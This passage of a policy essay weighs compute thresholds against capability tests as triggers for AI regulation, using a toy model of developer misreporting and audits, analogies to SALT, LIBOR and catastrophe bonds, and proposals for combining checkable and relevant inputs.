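The trade-off between relevance and checkability can be put into a small model. Input A follows the danger closely and misses 10% of dangerous models when developers report it honestly. Input B is cruder and misses 30%, but nobody can shade it. Developers report a share *q* of A's true crossings as "not crossed", and checks catch a share *c* of those false reports. A then misses

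0.10 + 0.90 × q × (1 − c).

The table gives the share of dangerous models that A misses.

| Share of true crossings that developers hide (q) | No checks | Checks catch 50% | Checks catch 75% | Checks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| 40% | 46% | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| 70% | 73% | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| 100% | 100% | 55% | 33% | 19% |

The two inputs are equally good when A misses 30%, which happens when q × (1 − c) is about 0.22. If developers hide fewer than 22% of true crossings, A is better even without checks. If they hide 40%, A is better as long as checks catch more than about 44% of false reports. Even if they hid every crossing, checks that caught 78% would be enough.

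This makes the objection about access a strong one. A regulator doesn't have to use the cruder input if it can get moderately good checks on the better one. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders previously had little way to check any of these.

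Access helps most with statements that records can show to be false. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't say confidently whether the pace of progress had doubled. If a company chose the lowest defensible estimate, an auditor who saw every figure behind it might still be unable to call the report false. For an input like the pace of progress, c may stay low however much access the auditor has.

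The model leaves out several things. Developers who expect to be caught will hide less, so better checks also lower q. If checks that catch 75% of false reports also halved q from 40% to 20%, A would miss about 15% instead of 19%. B's 30% isn't fixed either. If new methods or clever planning moved 23% of the dangerous models that B used to catch below its threshold, B would miss

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.23 ≈ 46%,

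the same as an unchecked A when developers hide 40% of crossings.

All these percentages are invented. Nobody has measured how many dangerous models a real trigger misses, because that would require a reliable list of dangerous models. The calculation still shows that anyone who prefers compute to a capability test must believe that developers would hide many crossings, that checks would miss many of those, and that compute would miss fewer dangerous models than the test would.

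### Missiles, interest rates and catastrophe bonds

The United States and the Soviet Union chose a checkable input in their SALT I agreement of 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which each side could count from its own satellites, and both sides promised not to interfere with those satellites. It didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count inside a missile. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their stocks of strategic warheads roughly doubled or more than doubled between 1970 and 1980. The Americans had begun deploying such missiles in 1970, before the agreement, which allowed the practice to continue. The START treaty of 1991 did limit warheads, the more relevant input, and let inspectors look at the front ends of missiles to check.

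LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, depended on an input that outsiders could hardly check. Each day, a panel of banks estimated the interest rate they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. Some traders persuaded colleagues to skew these estimates to make their trades more profitable, and during the financial crisis some banks gave low figures to look healthier. Basing the estimates on real loans was difficult because there were so few. In 2017 the head of Britain's financial regulator said that the banks on one panel had made only fifteen suitable transactions in a year. For dollar contracts, regulators promoted a replacement called SOFR, which is calculated from a huge volume of overnight loans secured by US government debt. SOFR is much harder to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect the risk that a bank might fail, so it can fall in a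 crisis while banks' borrowing costs rise. Many old contracts add a margin to make up the usual difference, such as 0.26161 percentage points for three-month loans, but this margin is fixed, so it doesn't increase when the difference widens in a crisis.

With catastrophe bonds, insurers and investors can choose either kind of input. Investors lose some or all of their money if a disaster meets the bond's trigger, and the insurer or government that issued the bond keeps the money to pay for the damage. Some bonds use a physical measurement, such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude, which the issuer can't inflate. But the measurement may not match the damage. When Hurricane Beryl struck Jamaica in July 2024, the country's bond paid nothing because the air pressure hadn't fallen far enough, though it paid its full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Other bonds use the insurer's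 own losses, which match its needs much better but take longer to settle and leave room for inflated claims. Much of the market still uses them, and investors accept this partly because the contracts provide for outside review of the losses and insurers usually bear part of the losses themselves.

LIBOR is the best argument for preferring a checkable input, because people distorted the estimates and a fairly close substitute was available. Training compute looks more like the missile launchers, because developers can get more capability out of each operation, just as the two governments put more warheads on each missile. The catastrophe bonds suggest that people with their own money at stake will often accept a private input if they can have it audited.

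### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute as a trigger. They rated eleven possible inputs on several features, in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table shows five of them.

| Input | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
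| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

None of the eleven inputs is rated "high" for both correlation with risk and verifiability by outsiders. Every input rated above "medium" for correlation gets only "medium" for verifiability. These ratings are judgements, and some now look doubtful. For example, loss was rated hard to circumvent, but Kaplan has since objected to the limits Pachocki proposed, partly on the grounds that a developer can easily change the loss.

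From this trade-off, Heim and Koessler conclude that how burdensome a duty is should depend on the quality of the input. A crude input like compute should trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine whether the developer needs more burdensome safeguards. Compute can also trigger precautions, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other fields also use simple measures as a first filter. American environmental regulators begin some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

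Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay that Cohere summarises. She argues that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, where the measured quantity, such as low birth weight, is clearly and directly related to harm. In AI, compute is supposed to indicate capability, and capability to indicate risk, but both connections are loose. A model's risk also depends on its training data, who uses it and what they use it for. Cohere adds that developers don't agree on how to count operations, and that probably no model had reached the thresholds when it wrote, so the thresholds might distract regulators from the risks of existing models.

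Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They describe compute as imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5. That might be good enough for deciding which models to test, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which are safe.

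Cohere's examples support its view that a fixed threshold goes out of date, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Cohere notes that Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. But the smaller model was trained on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Llama therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute, which is still a striking improvement for two models released seven months apart.

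Developments since 2024 support the critics on some points. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and rarely more than 14%. They also thought later training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Reinforcement learning has since become a major use of compute and accounts for much of a model's skill, as o3's lead over GPT-4o shows. Capable Claude models have also been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as critics of a fixed threshold would have expected.

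The two sides' recommendations are closer than their titles suggest. Cohere wants policymakers to consider thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and other measures to use alongside compute or instead of it. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with capability tests. They disagree mainly about whether compute is good enough to be the first measure regulators use.

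Updating the threshold isn't simple either. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. But they also let smaller companies train such models, and a lower threshold would burden more of those companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million. A start-up could afford $7 million, so Sacks' objection has some merit unless the rule also has a revenue threshold.

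### Definitions that outsiders can apply

In 2026, several researchers tried to design rules that are easy to check and still track the danger reasonably well. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the compute that companies spend on making their models more capable. They want a limit on that compute to slow progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to get around it. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even when they disagree about how much the activity improves capabilities.

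The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield don't adopt it, because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety research and serving customers. They also ignore activities that use very little compute. But they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would remove some of the exemptions, such as the one for narrow safety work, and accept more false alarms in return for fewer arguments.

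The AI Futures Project avoids a similar problem by changing what auditors check. One of its proposals would require companies to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects contain some of both, so companies would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work.

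This could also make the safety research less useful, because a company might keep its best code out of the published experiments. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, which is small enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies misused all of it, and raising the share once the rules work.

Another of its proposals would let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor can check that date in the training records. A capability limit would track the danger more closely, but it would require agreed tests. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

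The AI Futures Project would ideally like a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below, say, 1% a month. This would reward a company for anything that made its work safer, including methods that slow the work down. But if one assessor said 0.5% and another said 3%, no document could prove either wrong.

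A subjective limit creates a danger that the four-step argument leaves out. A government could use it to punish a company it disliked, or a company could bribe officials to be lenient, and nobody could prove that the assessment was biased. Either abuse would be easier to detect under a rule about compute, because the company either exceeded the limit or it didn't. Checkability can protect companies and the public from a bad regulator as well as a dishonest developer.

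### Combining a checkable input with a better one

A rule can use both kinds of input. The table extends the earlier model to three combined designs. Developers again hide 40% of A's true crossings. A wrongly flags 10% of harmless models if developers report it honestly, and B wrongly flags 20%. B can also be set to a low threshold, where it misses only 5% of dangerous models but flags half of the harmless ones, or a high threshold, where it misses 60% of dangerous models and flags 5% of harmless ones. The model assumes that the two inputs make their mistakes independently.

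| Design | Dangerous models missed, no checks on A | Dangerous models missed, checks catch 75% | Harmless models that bear the full duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 46% | 19% | 10% |
| B alone | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| B as a low filter, then A | 49% | 23% | 5% |
| Either A or B is enough | 14% | 6% | 28% |
| A, with B as a high backstop | 28% | 11% | 15% |

Heim and Koessler recommend *a filter followed by closer tests*. This design misses slightly more dangerous models than A alone, because the full duty applies only to models that both stages flag, but it gives inspectors less to do. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, about 55 go on to the closer tests, so inspectors can spend nearly twice as long on each. If that raised the share of false reports they catch from 75% to 90%, the design would miss about 18% of dangerous models, roughly the same as A alone, and would burden half as many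 harmless ones.

The filter's threshold has to be low for this to work. With B's ordinary threshold, which misses 30%, the combined design would miss 43% even if later checks caught 75% of false reports. The American state laws use compute as a filter this way, so a developer whose models all fall below 10^26 operations never faces the closer tests.

*Letting either input suffice* misses the fewest dangerous models in this example. Even if developers hid every crossing of A, the rule would miss no more than B's 30%. However, it subjects a larger number of harmless models to the full duty. The result also depends on the two inputs missing different models. If A also missed every model that B missed, the unchecked rule would miss 30% instead of 14%. European law works somewhat like this, since the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. Developers of models above the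 threshold can argue that their models pose no systemic risk, which should reduce false alarms.

*A checkable backstop behind judgement* leaves most decisions to experts but sets a point beyond which their opinion no longer matters. In the example, it misses 28% of dangerous models without checks, about the same as B alone, and burdens fewer harmless ones. It suits thresholds like Anthropic's for AI research, where no simple number measures the danger. The company's duty to seek outside review of a risk report depends on two of its own judgements. A backstop could require a review every year, whatever the company concludes, and anyone could check whether a year had passed. Illinois will similarly require large developers to have a yearly audit.

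McCandlish wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of individual training runs. The first two are harder for outsiders to establish, so a compute threshold would still be useful for duties that must begin before anyone has tested the model.

A model's results and its reported compute can also be used to check each other. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* suggests that surprisingly good results from a small amount of reported compute could be a sign of dubious reporting. Regulators could also compare the reported figure with public estimates and audit the companies that supply the computing power. Checking compute against results is an easy way to decide where to look, but it can't establish that anyone cheated. In 2026, it would have cast suspicion on Anthropic, and a regulator would have needed the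 training logs to tell whether the company was being dishonest or was just unusually efficient.
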